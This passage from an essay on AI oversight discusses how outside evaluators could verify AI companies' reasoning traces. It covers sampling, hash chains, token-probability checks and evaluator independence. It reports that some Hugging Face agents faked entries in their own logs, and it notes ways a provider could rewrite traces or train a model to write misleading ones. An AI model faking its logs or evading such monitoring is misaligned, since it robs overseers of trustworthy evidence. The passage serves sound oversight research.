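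Encrypted reasoning blocks offer a way to investigate incidents even under zero data retention. A customer could give the block to an evaluator and authorise the provider to decrypt it. The block's authentication tag would show that nobody had altered it. The provider would have to keep its old keys, and the evaluator would see only the blocks that customers had saved and chose to hand over.

The agreements with OpenAI largely avoid the privacy problem by concentrating on training and internal use. If evaluators need customers' conversations, software on the provider's servers could search them and show the evaluators only the relevant passages, with personal details removed. The filters that Ahrend and colleagues tested missed too much to protect privacy on their own, so the evaluators would also need a legal duty of confidentiality.

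### How an evaluator can tell that nothing is missing

Wijk and colleagues found out how incomplete their first set of Hugging Face transcripts was because they had a separate record, the agents' messages, to compare it with. Evaluators can use the same method elsewhere. They pick events at random from a record that the company did not prepare for them, such as computing logs, and ask for the trace behind each event. If a share f of the traces is missing at random, the chance that a sample of n events reveals at least one gap is:

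chance = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of traces missing (%) | Sample needed for a 95% chance of noticing |
|---|---|
| 10 | 29 |
| 1 | 299 |
| 0.1 | 2,995 |

Sampling can catch carelessness, but it is less likely to catch a company that removes only its three most embarrassing traces. To guard against deletion or editing, the provider's software could give every trace a serial number and compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. Each day the provider would combine the hashes into one and give it to the evaluator, without revealing anything about the text. Months later, the evaluator could request any trace by its number and check it against that day's combined hash, and a missing number would reveal a deletion. If the hashes are combined in pairs, a standard method, checking one trace among a million requires only about 20 other hashes.

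The software has to record the trace where the model cannot alter it, since some of the Hugging Face agents faked entries in their own logs. Even then, a hash only proves that the text has not changed since the provider computed it. A dishonest provider could rewrite the trace before computing the hash, much as the attacks on CoIn used invented reasoning to inflate the bill.

An evaluator with access to the model can help detect altered traces by feeding the recorded trace back into the model and checking the probability it assigns to each token. Text that another model has tidied up will usually contain words that the original model would rarely have produced. This check would not catch a provider that had trained the model itself to write misleading traces, so evaluators also need to see what the reward programs received.

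### Preventing leaks

Each person who can read a secret trace could leak it. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors include a secure workspace on its premises, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Transluce's staff will work on devices that OpenAI provides. If evaluators read traces in OpenAI's workspace or on its devices and cannot copy them in bulk, someone who breaks into the evaluators' own systems can steal much less.

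Attackers do target outside evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key it used to run public models, and that in May they tried to reach internal data through a part of its systems it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses. Evaluators can also improve security. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

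Rules for outside evaluators should reflect what an attacker or competitor could do with leaked text. The student models in Zhang and colleagues' experiments learned from about 10,000 examples, so stopping evaluators from exporting traces in bulk protects most of the traces' commercial value. Thirty passages quoted in a report would be almost useless for distillation, so fear of copying is a poor reason to refuse them, though a company may still need to remove a password or a detail that would help an attacker.

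### Are chosen evaluators independent enough?

An evaluator that offends a company may lose its access, a risk the public doesn't face when criticising the company. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it is too small and any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. He also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He thinks the rules that govern accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

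Anthropic has compared its arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison makes the arrangement look more independent than it is, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

Evaluators can also have financial ties to the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) specifies that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its assessment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. OpenAI is not paying Transluce. Goodfire's position is more awkward because, according to a report cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined.

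Evaluators have so far been willing to criticize AI developers, even at the risk of some friction. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. METR recommended that readers use its original review, even though Anthropic was expected to correct the report. Apollo complained about OpenAI less than three weeks after announcing its pilot. However, the public would not know if evaluators had softened or dropped other criticism to protect their access.

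*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that private inspection would be inadequate even if every evaluator were perfectly independent. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Auditors can check accounts in private because their profession agrees on how to do it, but when experts disagree about what the evidence means, other researchers need to see it. This applies to traces, since the finding about the Hugging Face agents' motives depends on how a model classified what the agents wrote.

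Publishing the traces that released models produce for customers would only partly answer this objection, because much of the evidence about training and internal agents would remain inside the companies. Vetted evaluators can get access to that evidence. They could also publish a small random sample of traces after a delay, along with the passages their conclusions depend on. Other researchers could then check the evaluators' interpretation without getting enough text to train a competing model.

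Using several evaluators would make it harder for a company to rely on one sympathetic reader, especially if two of them examined the same traces separately. The evaluators would need to use similar methods for this to work. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has warned that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare.

Under these arrangements, AI companies still decide who gets access. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress demand METR's unredacted findings about Anthropic, by subpoena if necessary. The EU would not need a new institution, because the AI Act already allows the Commission to appoint its own experts. Some doubt remains about whether access to a model includes its raw traces, and the EU could remove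 it by stating that it does.
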